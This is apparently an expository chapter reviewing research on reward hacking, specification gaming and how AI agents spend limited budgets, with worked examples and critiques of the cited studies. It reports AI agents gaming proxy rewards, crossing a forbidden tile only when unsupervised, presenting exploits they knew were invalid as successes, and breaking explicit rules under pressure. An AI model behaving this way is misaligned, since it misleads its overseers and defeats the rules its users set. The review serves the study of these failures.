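Even a perfectly patient agent can learn only from what it tries. Suppose the shop's agent has two options at every step and starts by choosing at random. On average, it completes the 5-step shortcut once in 32 attempts and the 20-step repair about once in a million. In 10,000 training episodes, it would find the shortcut about 300 times and have about a 1% chance of finding the repair. If episodes ended after 15 steps, it could never complete the repair.

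Success with the shortcut then makes the agent explore less. Once it takes the shortcut's first step 99% of the time, it is another fifty times less likely to try the proper repair.

Çağatan and Zhao argue that this explains much of what they saw. Their training algorithm samples several attempts from the same starting point and strengthens those that score better than the rest, so it cannot strengthen a route that no attempt contains. On a map called Boat Race, the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. A hidden score, not used in training, measures progress around the circuit. The models learned to step on and off a single arrow tile, and at the two largest sizes they ended with about 22 points of reward and a hidden score near 0. The researchers say that the models found this trick immediately and never sampled a full lap.

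Exploration may be only part of the cause. A much larger model that Çağatan and Zhao tested without further training completed laps, with a hidden score of 48, but earned only about 24 points of reward. If the episodes were equally long, laps earned hardly more reward than the trick, so training would have favored laps only weakly, even in a run that sampled a few.

Another map, Absent Supervisor, has a forbidden tile on the short way to the goal. Crossing it always lowers the hidden score but lowers the reward only when a supervisor is present. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25 before its training had converged. The larger model scored about 15 points higher on both measures, so the gap between them stayed at about 15, as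 one would expect if it had learned to go around the tile under supervision and to cross it otherwise. Better exploration can't remove that gap, because crossing the tile unsupervised earns more reward.

Attempts to widen the search support this reading. A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. A longer memory of past moves did not help, and neither did giving credit for single steps instead of whole attempts. A small bonus for varied output left the shortcuts in place, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent.

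An agent that never finds the long route differs from a satisficer, though it can look like one because it keeps using the first method that earned a reward. If one lucky attempt scored 1 instead of 0.8, training would make the agent more likely to repeat it, whereas a satisficer with a standard of 0.8 would have stopped looking.

### The easiest cue first

Even an agent that tries every kind of behaviour can learn a shortcut, because neural networks tend to learn simple predictive features before complicated ones. Researchers call this shortcut learning. For example, if nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, a network can label the pictures correctly by recognising the grass.

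The same thing can happen in a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to score answers. Its score then serves as the reward. Suppose that in the model's training examples, every good answer (target +1) is correct and long, and every bad one (target −1) is wrong and short. The network receives correctness as a signal of +1 or −1, and length, which is easier to detect, as +2 or −2. It multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at zero, and each changes in proportion to the remaining error times its signal.

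The weight on length therefore grows twice as fast. The error disappears when the weights reach 0.4 for length and 0.2 for correctness, so more training on the same examples would change nothing. Length then supplies 0.8 of the score and correctness 0.2. But a long wrong answer scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a short correct one scores −0.6. An agent that maximizes this score will write long answers whether or not they are right. Adding long wrong answers to the training examples would fix the reward model, but a more patient agent or a wider search would not.

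Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call cues like length "survivor features" because they survive when a reward model compresses many human criteria into one number. Producing these features is easier than improving the reasoning, so training shifts toward them. Wang and colleagues propose this compression account as a hypothesis to organise existing findings, so its fit with those findings is only weak support.

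Limited capacity seems to make the problem worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models that had to stay closer to their starting behaviour, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the damage from too much optimization and may have increased it.

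### When the shortcut scores highest

In the first example, a patient agent that explored widely would choose the proper repair. But if the check gave the shortcut a reward of 1.1, perhaps because the special case runs faster than real code, the shortcut would be the best policy for the reward as the designer wrote it. This would hold whatever the discount factor and however much the agent explored.

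More optimization only strengthens it. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to a weight λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The best policy then follows Ortega and Braun's choice rule, with the starting model in the role of habit and 1/λ in place of β. If the starting model writes a special case 1% of the time, and a special case pays 0.1 more than a repair, then the best policy writes one:

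- 2.7% of the time when λ is 0.1,
- 60% of the time when λ is 0.02,
- 99.6% of the time when λ is 0.01.

The difference in reward stays constant, and only the optimization pressure changes. With enough pressure, a small flaw in the proxy determines the outcome in almost every case.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) published an early systematic study of this effect, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents with networks of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards, in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and with four of those it fell suddenly.

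One agent controlled a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for average speed across all cars, as a proxy for short average journey time. With a small network, it merged, which slowed the traffic slightly, but with a larger one it stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose, for example, that merging slows all 20 cars to 27 metres per second. If the car stops instead, the other 19 travel at 30 and the average across all 20 is 28.5, even though one traveller never arrives.

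The other four proxies did no harm as the networks grew, so a flawed proxy doesn't always lead to reward hacking. In the video game, though, training on one of these proxies raised both the proxy and true rewards at first, then reduced the true reward when it went on long enough.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for the point at which further optimization starts to do harm. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human. Its judgements trained smaller proxy models, and the researchers then optimized language models against the proxies. One method was to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed

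*d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning it followed *d*(α − β log *d*). In both formulas α captures the initial gain and β how quickly the proxy fails.

Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for illustration, the gold score reaches its peak of 1 at *d* = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of 60,000 raises the proxy score further but lowers the gold score to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction at 60,000. They also found that a KL penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early.

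Unlike Pan and colleagues, they found that larger models did not overoptimize more. The two models they compared, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. Size probably matters most when it makes a new exploit possible. Pan and colleagues varied size by a factor of at least a hundred and counted behaviour that appeared only in the larger networks, so the two results may be compatible.

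### Optimizing too well

A satisficer stops while better-scoring options remain, whereas the agents in these experiments keep pursuing a higher score after it no longer reflects better work. The small traffic networks did what the designers wanted because they were worse at maximizing speed. Similarly, the satisficer in the previous section usually avoided special cases because it stopped early.

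The worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also puts her effort where the bonus is, but she stops when more work isn't worth it to her. Training, by contrast, continues for as long as developers pay for it.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model an extreme case. A designer can convey only a limited amount of information about what she wants, and a very capable agent maximizes the resulting proxy. They prove that under certain conditions the outcome is worse than if the agent had acted at random, and they attribute the harm to the agent's "extraordinary competence".

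One example is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, so the grid would keep running as before. The theory also implies that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. However, this depends on the assumption that nearly all possible outcomes are worth close to nothing to the designer, so that an agent aiming at the wrong one almost always does badly. That assumption is more plausible for an agent that can rearrange the world than for one that fixes invoices.

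Limiting search or training can protect the designer when the policy that scores best on the proxy is a harmful shortcut. But when an agent takes a shortcut because it discounts future rewards or explores poorly, more patience or a wider search might have led it to the intended solution, so a remedy for one cause of shortcuts can make another worse.

### What recent experiments have added

Much of the newer work concerns reasoning models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers would not want. In one, a customer-service agent should send every customer a link for rating its work, but it can leave out the link when the customer is angry.

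The researchers compared four open models with versions that developers had trained further, mainly by reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four trained versions exploited the tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because the training included many coding problems. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since the original models sometimes made too little progress on a task to exploit it.

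In the same study, all six models that the researchers tested at both low and high reasoning effort exploited tasks more often at high effort, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. This is some evidence against the idea that models exploit tasks because they have too little room to think, since more reasoning should then reduce the rate. But two Claude models had their own highest rates, or tied for highest, with no reasoning at all.

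*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked what models learn before they start to hack a proxy reward. The models first got better at judging whether their own answers were correct, then at predicting how the proxy would score them, and then at reasoning about exploits. The rate of hacking rose sharply only after that. Switching to a reward that measured the real goal suppressed the hacking but left these abilities largely in place, and hacking returned quickly when the researchers restored the proxy. Correcting a reward late in training may therefore change what a model does without removing what it has learned.

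Another approach is to restrict the training itself. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that in training on mathematics, the direction of a model's parameter updates changed much more in runs that led to reward hacking than in clean ones. Confining the updates to directions from a clean run delayed the shortcut and preserved more of the model's performance. Like a KL penalty, this limits how far optimization can go but does not fix the flaw in the reward.

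Models that learn to hack rewards in training can also become misaligned more broadly, as a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic found. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) follow up that study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

### Shortcuts planted in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents take shortcuts when an honest route is open. Seven agents were asked to write code that makes predictions from a table of data. They could score their code on a public test set as often as they liked, while a second test set stayed hidden. Each of the three tasks contained a planted shortcut that raised only the public score.

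In the first task, every row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the same entities appear in the training data and the public test. About 40% of the variation in the target comes from 50 measured features, 40% from a fixed offset for each entity, and 20% from noise. A model that uses only the features leaves at least 60% of the variation unexplained. Averaging each entity's four training rows to estimate its offset reduces that to about 25%, which makes the typical error about a third smaller. The hidden test contains new entities, so these averages don't help there.

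In the second task, rows in the public test have near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target. In the third task, the labels are random, so an honest agent can only report that there is nothing to predict.

Half of the runs included a validity rule. It told agents not to rely on duplicates, entity overlap or similar shortcuts, and to reject any experiment that seemed to depend on one. Two language models judged each run, and these are the shares they classified as reward hacking:

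| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The overall rate was 57.1%, with 82.5% in the task with entities, 72.5% in the task with near-copies and 16.3% in the task with coin flips. The rule lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points, mostly because of GPT-5.4. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs.

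The label "reward hacking" is broad here because the judges had to apply it to any submission that used the planted shortcut, even if the agent had arrived there by ordinary optimization. Without the validity rule, the instructions did not say that predictions had to work for new entities. Averaging by group is a common technique, and the instructions listed it among their sample experiments. The 54% rate after an explicit ban is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the overall 57.1%.

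Prasad and colleagues also say that agents frequently submitted exploits they recognized as invalid. In 17% of the 681 runs where both judges found reward hacking, the agent questioned in its notes whether its method was valid. In 43%, it identified the shortcut but presented it as a success, and in another 33% it raised only general concerns about overfitting. So agents often recognized the shortcut but much less often acknowledged that it was invalid.

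The validity rule did change what the agents wrote. In matched pairs of runs where they hacked both with and without the rule, they noted that the method was invalid in 10% of runs without the rule and 27% of runs with it.

The experiment doesn't show that agents took the shortcuts because they were short of time. They had a time budget and could check a timer, but Prasad and colleagues neither state the budget's length nor vary it. The evaluations ran quickly, and agents were told to keep experimenting until someone stopped them. More time would not have let honest work score as well as the shortcuts either. In the first task, no amount of work on the features can recover the entity offsets, so the shortcut gives the best public score, which agents were told to improve.

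A shortage of data may have contributed to the reward hacking. The rate fell from 71% with 100 rows to 48% with 100,000, and the researchers suggest that more data makes the honest signal easier to learn. But the rate did not fall this way in the task with entities.

In pilot runs on a different task, the researchers reduced the computing budget for each experiment, set unattainable targets and told agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results. They saw no clear cheating, but they ran too few of these tests to rule out an effect. Running the same BAITBENCH tasks with time limits of ten minutes and ten hours would show whether time pressure makes agents take the bait more often.

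## How language-model agents spend a limited budget

BAITBENCH gave its agents a time budget but did not vary it. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) varied the budget and kept the tasks the same. It gave language models sets of six problems, with one budget shared across each set, so whatever a model used on one problem was no longer available for the other five.

### Six problems, one budget

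Each set contains three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one, all from mathematics, competitive programming or abstract reasoning. A problem counts as easy if three reference models needed little text to answer it. The prompt gives the model all six problems and the size of the budget, and instructs it to get as many right as possible.

The researchers first measured how many tokens or actions each model uses on such sets without a limit. They then gave it a budget of 20% of that number (strong pressure) or 80% (moderate pressure). In one version of the test, the model only writes text, and the budget limits tokens. In the other, it works on a computer, and the budget limits actions such as running a program, but not thinking.

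A model could score low at 20% just because 20% is too little. For comparison, the researchers ran each model on every problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels, and calculated which split of the shared budget would have produced the most correct answers on average. Suppose the budget is 20 units, and the model solves problem A 80% of the time with 5 units, problem B every time with 10, and problem C 60% of the time with 20. Giving 5 units to A and 10 to B produces 1.8 correct answers on average and leaves 5 units for another problem, whereas giving all 20 to C produces 0.6.

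Here are the average numbers of correct answers out of six for two of the models in the text-only version:

| Model and subject | 20%: model / best split | 80%: model / best split |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mathematics | 2.34 / 3.94 | 3.94 / 5.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming | 1.38 / 3.12 | 3.06 / 4.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, abstract reasoning | 2.24 / 4.02 | 2.90 / 4.64 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, mathematics | 3.54 / 3.70 | 4.32 / 5.06 |
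| Qwen3.7-Max, programming | 1.42 / 2.94 | 3.44 / 5.24 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, abstract reasoning | 2.76 / 4.06 | 3.82 / 4.70 |

In mathematics, DeepSeek needed 80% of its usual tokens to match what the best split achieved with 20%. Across six models, the best split scored higher in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, pressure and version. The exception was a tie for Claude Opus 4.8 in mathematics with tools, where the budget was a single action, so there was almost nothing to divide.

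A larger budget did not always help. With tools, three of the six models scored lower in mathematics or abstract reasoning at the 80% budget than at the 20% budget. GLM-5.2's mathematics score, for example, fell from 4.48 to 4.16.

### What the best split knows

The best split uses the results of 25 earlier runs on every problem, information that no agent could have. An agent that reads six unfamiliar problems has to guess which ones will need little of its budget, and it may have to spend part of that budget to find out. Wang and colleagues therefore present the gap as a diagnostic, not as a shortfall that a model could be sure of closing.

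Chance also inflates the best split's score. Suppose two problems each have a 50% chance of success and need the same amount of the budget, which is only enough for one. The best split picks the problem that succeeded more often in its five runs and is scored on that observed rate, which averages 62%. The chance of success in a new run would still be 50%. If luck added 12 percentage points to each of four problems, it would explain about half a correct answer, while DeepSeek's gap in mathematics at 20% is 1.6 correct answers.

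Three of the reference scores are higher than the described method allows. The smallest budget level for a problem is 5% of a model's usual use for a whole set, so a 20% budget can cover at most four problems. But the best split in the text-only version averages 4.02 correct answers for DeepSeek and 4.06 for Qwen in abstract reasoning, and 4.30 for Claude Opus 4.8 in mathematics. Either the description or these figures must be wrong, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain.

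Some budgets were also too small to test allocation. Under strong pressure, GPT-5.5, which ran with its thinking turned off, had 36 tokens for six abstract-reasoning problems. That is barely enough to write six answers, so its score of 0.34 is weak evidence of how it divides a budget.

The researchers also compared the models with an equal split, which gives each problem a sixth of the budget. According to the abstract, the equal split did better than three of the six models under moderate pressure without tools, but the results section lists four: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. Either way, the comparison is biased toward the equal split, because a problem counts as solved if any of its 25 solo runs solved it within its share of the budget. If all 25 runs stayed within that share, a problem that the model solves one time in ten would count as solved 93% of the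 time.

### Spending in the order of the page

The order in which the models spent their budget is better evidence of poor allocation, because it does not depend on a reference split. In the text-only version under strong pressure, the first problem on the page took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, depending on the model, compared with an even share of 16.7%. Under moderate pressure, it took between 16.9% and 23.5%. The researchers had arranged the problems at random, so the first was no easier or more valuable than the rest. Even so, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both levels of pressure.

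Concentrating on a few problems can be sensible when the budget cannot cover six, but the model should choose the ones that need the least of it. These models behaved more like the weighted-adding strategy in Payne and colleagues' simulation, which finished processing one option before starting the next. This mistake is easy to make in the text-only version because the model has its total budget but no running count of what it has used.

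With tools, the agent can see how many actions remain. Ten people read the records to find the main cause each time an agent missed a problem that the best split of the budget would have covered. Under strong pressure, the most common cause for four of the six models was using up the budget on other problems, which accounted for 42% of the misses for GLM-5.2 and 95% for Hy-3. Under moderate pressure, the most common cause for four models was stopping after partial progress, which accounted for 38% to 67% of their misses. In these cases, the model started a problem that it could solve alone within the budget, then left it without submitting an answer. Only one person labelled each record, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed on the cause.

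Wang and colleagues also tried to improve how agents allocated their actions by imposing two rules. The simpler rule made an agent spend one action on every problem before spending a second on any. The stricter version also limited repeated checks of an unchanged answer once the agent had tried every problem. They tested both rules under strong pressure on three models with tools, and at least one rule raised the score in six of nine combinations of model and subject. Programming scores improved for all three models. DeepSeek's rose from 2.60 to 4.10 under the simpler rule, compared with 4.90 for the best split. In abstract reasoning, however, the same rule reduced Hy-3's score from 1.22 to 0.48.

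The researchers explain this by saying that programming gives better feedback, because compiling and testing a program shows whether more work on it is worthwhile. The size of the budgets suggests a simpler explanation. In programming, the three models had seven or eight actions, enough to try every problem once. In the other subjects they had two or three, too few to try every problem, so the limit on repeated checks could never take effect. The two rules therefore differed only in wording in those subjects. DeepSeek still scored 4.56 in mathematics with one rule and 4.90 with the other, so differences of this size may come from wording or chance.

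### A limit that is further away than it seems

An agent can also stop too soon because it misjudges how much budget is left. One such budget is the context window, the maximum amount of text that a language model can hold at once. The software company Cognition noticed the problem when it rebuilt its programming agent, Devin, around a model that newer ones have since replaced. According to *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it wrongly judged that its window was nearly full. Its estimates of how many tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low.

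Cognition called this "context anxiety". The name describes a pattern of behaviour and is not evidence that the model feels anything.

Reminders at the start of a session were not enough to stop the behaviour, so Cognition repeated them at the end of the prompt. Cognition also separated the perceived limit from the real one by turning on a version of the model with a window of 1 million tokens but capping its use at 200,000. After 150,000 tokens, an agent had only 50,000 left, but as far as it could tell it had 850,000. It then worked normally, without the shortcuts, which should have continued if the real limit had caused them. However, Cognition published no measurements, and the version with the larger window may have differed in other ways.

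Long text can also reduce performance by itself, as *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports for five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) links long contexts to premature, uncertain answers in search tasks. An agent that finishes early in a long session may therefore be responding to the amount of text, the limit it expects, or both. Length probably explains little of the gap in R³-Bench, because accuracy fell by an average of about one percentage point when Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked them to answer only one.

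### Estimating the tokens a task needs

A model can misjudge how much space a task requires, as well as how much it has left. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context* with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so twelve disks take 4,095. At ten tokens per move, writing them out would take about 41,000 tokens. The models could typically produce between 60,000 and 128,000 tokens, enough for the solution but with limited room for reasoning.

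A panel of language models searched 1,585 answers from six models for remarks that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity. Such remarks appeared in 73% of failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% of those by DeepSeek R1, but only 11% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that Cognition had written about. When the researchers compared answers from the same model on stacks of the same size, answers with such remarks were correct 15 percentage points less often. Among the correct answers, those with such remarks were 54% longer than those without.

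The researchers then asked each model to estimate how many tokens the solution had required. Models that had made such remarks overestimated by 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the work leads a model to give up. That is plausible, but they asked for the estimate after the answer, so the causation could run the other way. Struggling with a puzzle may lead a model both to remark on its length and to overestimate it afterward. Wrong answers with such remarks used more tokens than wrong answers without them, so "giving up" did not always mean stopping early.

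### Impatience with time to spare

Agents can also stop too soon when they know how much time they have. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 AI research tasks, some of which take more than a day. One agent had started a training run that needed about 10 hours, and it still had about 21 hours left. It noted that training was slow and its time limited, then stopped the run to try a simpler method. Letting the run finish would have left about 11 hours for that method. Stopping would have made sense if the results had looked poor, but the agent gave speed as its reason.

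Wu and colleagues call this impatience. They describe only this one case, so it does not show how common the failure is. They also found that GPT-5 began looping rapidly through actions once training started and ended its attempts early, while Claude Sonnet 4 correctly paused until training was done. An agent that produces text whenever it gets a turn has to learn that waiting is sometimes the best action.

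Some agents in the same study took another shortcut for a different reason. They had to write reasoned explanations to accompany questions and answers, and when they failed to generate proper ones, they often pasted each question and answer into the same few stock phrases. These failures could happen with plenty of time left.

### When stopping early is right

Stopping early is efficient if the remaining budget would do more good elsewhere. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem if it uses another 20,000 tokens, but the same tokens would solve an average of 0.5 problems elsewhere in the set. The agent should then move on. If the tokens have no other use and there is no value in saving them, moving on would be premature.

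To stop at the right time, an agent needs reasonable estimates of its chance of success and the tokens it still needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models can make these estimates. They recorded each model working on a task without a budget limit, then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would use. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, searching for information, repairing software and managing a warehouse.

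In all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated how much more of the budget they needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they usually still rated success as possible after using 60% of the budget, and predicted failure only in the last 20%. Models that solved more tasks tended to make better estimates, but the correlation was only about 0.35.

These errors are the opposite of the one Cognition described. The agent underestimates the work ahead and continues with a task it should abandon, whereas in Cognition's case it underestimates the space it has left and abandons work it could finish.

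The late warnings are still useful. Lin and colleagues found that stopping whenever a model declared a task impossible saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens on failed runs, and lowered the success rate by between 1.6 and 4.2 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the agent fails. If it makes 100 attempts at 10,000 tokens each and 40 fail, each success takes about 16,700 tokens on average. If stopping saves 28% of the tokens on the failures and loses 4.2 successes, the 112,000 tokens saved could be enough for about 6.7 successes on similar tasks. With only 10 failures, the savings would be enough for about 2.5 successes, fewer than the 4.2 lost, so the agent would do better to keep going. A live agent would also use tokens to make the estimates.

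Igbinedion and colleagues tried to train away context anxiety, and their results also show that persistence does not always help. They trained a smaller model on correct solutions that contained no remarks about running out of room. On puzzles with seven disks, a size not used in this training, the share of answers with such remarks fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only two of 30 puzzles, up from one. The trained model often wrote much longer answers before failing, so most of its extra persistence was wasted.

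The training was more useful on puzzles that the model could usually solve. With five disks, the share of answers that mentioned running out of room fell from 28% to 12%, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Accuracy on the same puzzles fell to 47% when the researchers trained the model on all correct solutions, including those that mentioned running out of room.

### Training for a token limit

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier methods for training models to budget, instead of relying on rules imposed from outside. L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck, uses reinforcement learning to control how long a model reasons. DAPO lowers the reward in proportion to the tokens a model uses beyond a fixed limit. The developers of Kimi K3 trained separate versions for different levels of effort,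 with a reward that drops suddenly at the limit, and then combined them into one model.

A penalty proportional to overspending can still reward a model for exceeding its limit. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each 1% over the limit subtracts 0.01. A correct answer that exceeds the limit by half scores 0.5, which is still better than a wrong answer within the limit. But a model that habitually exceeds the limit produces no answer if the user cuts it off there.

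Lin and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on example budget estimates, which raised its accuracy at judging whether a task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. The model remained poor at estimating amounts. Even after additional training with reinforcement learning, its estimated ranges contained the true remaining budget only 47% of the time. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely.

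### Training for a deadline on the clock

*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's budget as elapsed time, which includes both generating text and waiting for tools. A token budget leaves out the waiting. If each action takes 50 seconds to return a result, no model can take more than 12 actions in ten minutes. If results come back immediately, a model that needs 2 seconds per action can take 300 in the same period, and one that needs 6 seconds can take 100. In one text-based game with no delay, a model with 8 billion parameters beat two larger ones at short time limits because it could act more often. With a delay of about 50 seconds, the largest model did best in all four games.

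Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples that kept to a time limit, and then by reinforcement learning. A late answer earned 0, and a wrong but punctual answer earned a small fixed reward. A correct, punctual answer earned that reward plus a reward for accuracy and a bonus of

λ sin(π*t*/2*T*),

where *t* is the time used, *T* is the limit and λ sets the size of the bonus. An answer at half the limit earns about 71% of the full bonus, and one just before the limit earns nearly all of it. This discourages premature stopping, but it also rewards a model for using time it may not need. A user who pays by the minute would want the bonus to run the other way.

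When the limit was three-quarters of the model's usual time, the trained model finished 53% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, on time. Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size without this training, finished 30%. The difference in accuracy was smaller, 33% against 27%, so many of the additional on-time answers were wrong. The trained model checked the timer on every problem, and Qwen3-8B did so on 53% of them. The trained model had also learned from a million solutions by a much larger model, so some of the gain may come from greater skill at mathematics.

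### Rewarding success within the budget

Lamb and colleagues trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on tasks in simulated apps and in a small grid world. At every turn, the agent received its total and remaining budget, measured in tokens, turns or calls to an app. Even with this information, the untrained models usually failed on app tasks with a limit of 36 turns. The larger model succeeded within the budget 37% of the time and the smaller 19%.

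The stronger training rewards raised both success within the budget and the share of runs that stayed inside it. The larger trained models also adapted to their budgets, making about 1.9 calls per turn when they had 10 turns and about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. A model rewarded only for completing the task made about one call per turn whatever its budget. The improvements carried over to budgets not used in training and to another set of assistant tasks. But the researchers trained a separate model for each environment and type of budget, so this is not yet a general ability to ration scarce resources.

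The size of the penalty for overspending determines when an agent should stop. Suppose it has a chance *q* of finishing correctly within the budget and will otherwise exceed it. Success earns 1, exceeding the budget subtracts *k*, and stopping now earns 0. Continuing is worthwhile if *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) is above zero, which means

*q* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

If *k*, the penalty for an overrun, is zero, the agent should continue whenever it has any chance of success. If *k* is 1, it should continue only if its chance is above 50%. A user who would lose only a quarter of the task's value from an overrun should set *k* to 0.25, so the agent continues whenever its chance is above 20%. Setting *k* to 1 would make the agent stop too soon for that user.

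Lamb and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. On average across budgets, a reward of 1 for success within the budget and 0 otherwise came within 3.3 percentage points of the best method's success rate. Subtracting 1 for exceeding the budget generally produced the fewest overruns but widened the gap to 6 points. A penalty proportional to the overspending had the largest gap, 14 points. A reward that penalised both the frequency and the size of overruns had the smallest, 2.9 points.

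Agents also learned more when they could exceed the budget but got no reward if they did than when training cut them off at the limit. The gap was 3.3 points with the first training method and 7.6 with the second. Letting an agent continue past the limit gives the training algorithm examples of later actions to discourage.

All these rewards depend on checking whether the agent has finished the task. If the online shop's agent has enough steps for the shortcut but not the proper repair, training it to stay within its budget also trains it to take the shortcut.

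## What agents do when they cannot finish within the rules

Suppose the online shop requires a colleague to review every repair, but its agent has ten minutes left and no colleague is free for an hour. The agent can release the repair without a review, falsely claim that a review took place, or report that it could not finish. Only the last option follows the rules, but it leaves the customers with wrong invoices for now.

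An agent that skips the review may give the rule as much weight as before, like the consultant who dropped her check when time ran short. To find out whether pressure changes that weight, researchers have to keep the rule equally hard to follow and vary only the pressure.

### Rules that conflict with the goal

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) distinguish three sources of pressure on agents. Resource scarcity means having too little time or money, or too few steps, to comply. Environmental friction includes tools that keep failing, missing information and rules too rigid for the situation. Social inducement comes from users who stress urgency, plead or threaten, and from efficient but unauthorized options.

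In a first trial, agents planned trips without any urgent messages. They followed fewer of the rules when the task ran past 50 steps or when the tools sometimes returned errors. The main experiment used trip planning, websites, software tools and a medical scenario, with strict rules that conflicted with the user's goal. In one case, the agent had to get someone to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying. It searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight as an exception.

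The researchers measured rule adherence as the average share of applicable rules the agent satisfied at each step. They measured goal success as the share of episodes in which the agent either reached the goal, even by breaking a rule, or correctly refused an impossible task.

| Model | Rule adherence: low / high pressure | Goal success: low / high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 / 0.322 | 0.131 / 0.092 |
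| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 / 0.328 | 0.122 / 0.116 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 / 0.397 | 0.481 / 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 / 0.468 | 0.663 / 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 / 0.545 | 0.609 / 0.690 |

Jiang and Tang, who tested only older models, conclude that capable agents strategically trade safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest fall in adherence and also reached fewer goals, and both Qwen models fell on both measures too. These three models may have tried to trade safety for success and failed, or they may just have made more mistakes. GPT-4o's higher success is also ambiguous, because it could include more correct refusals.

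The adherence score is a poor measure of how often agents took the decisive forbidden step. In an episode of 50 steps with one rule to check at each, an agent that follows every rule until it books the forbidden flight at the end still scores 0.98 out of 1. GPT-4o also failed 29% of the checks under low pressure, so many of its violations need an explanation other than pressure.

To study motives, Jiang and Tang had GPT-4o read each agent's written reasoning and rate, from 0 to 5, how far the agent justified breaking a rule it had acknowledged. Qwen3-8B scored 1.6 and GPT-4o scored 4.6, which the researchers take as a sign that weaker models lose track of rules while stronger ones rationalize breaking them. But GPT-4o's score came from rating its own reasoning, and a model that explains itself more fully gives the judge more text in which to find rationalization. The researchers acknowledge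 the risk of bias, and they compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings only on a small subset.

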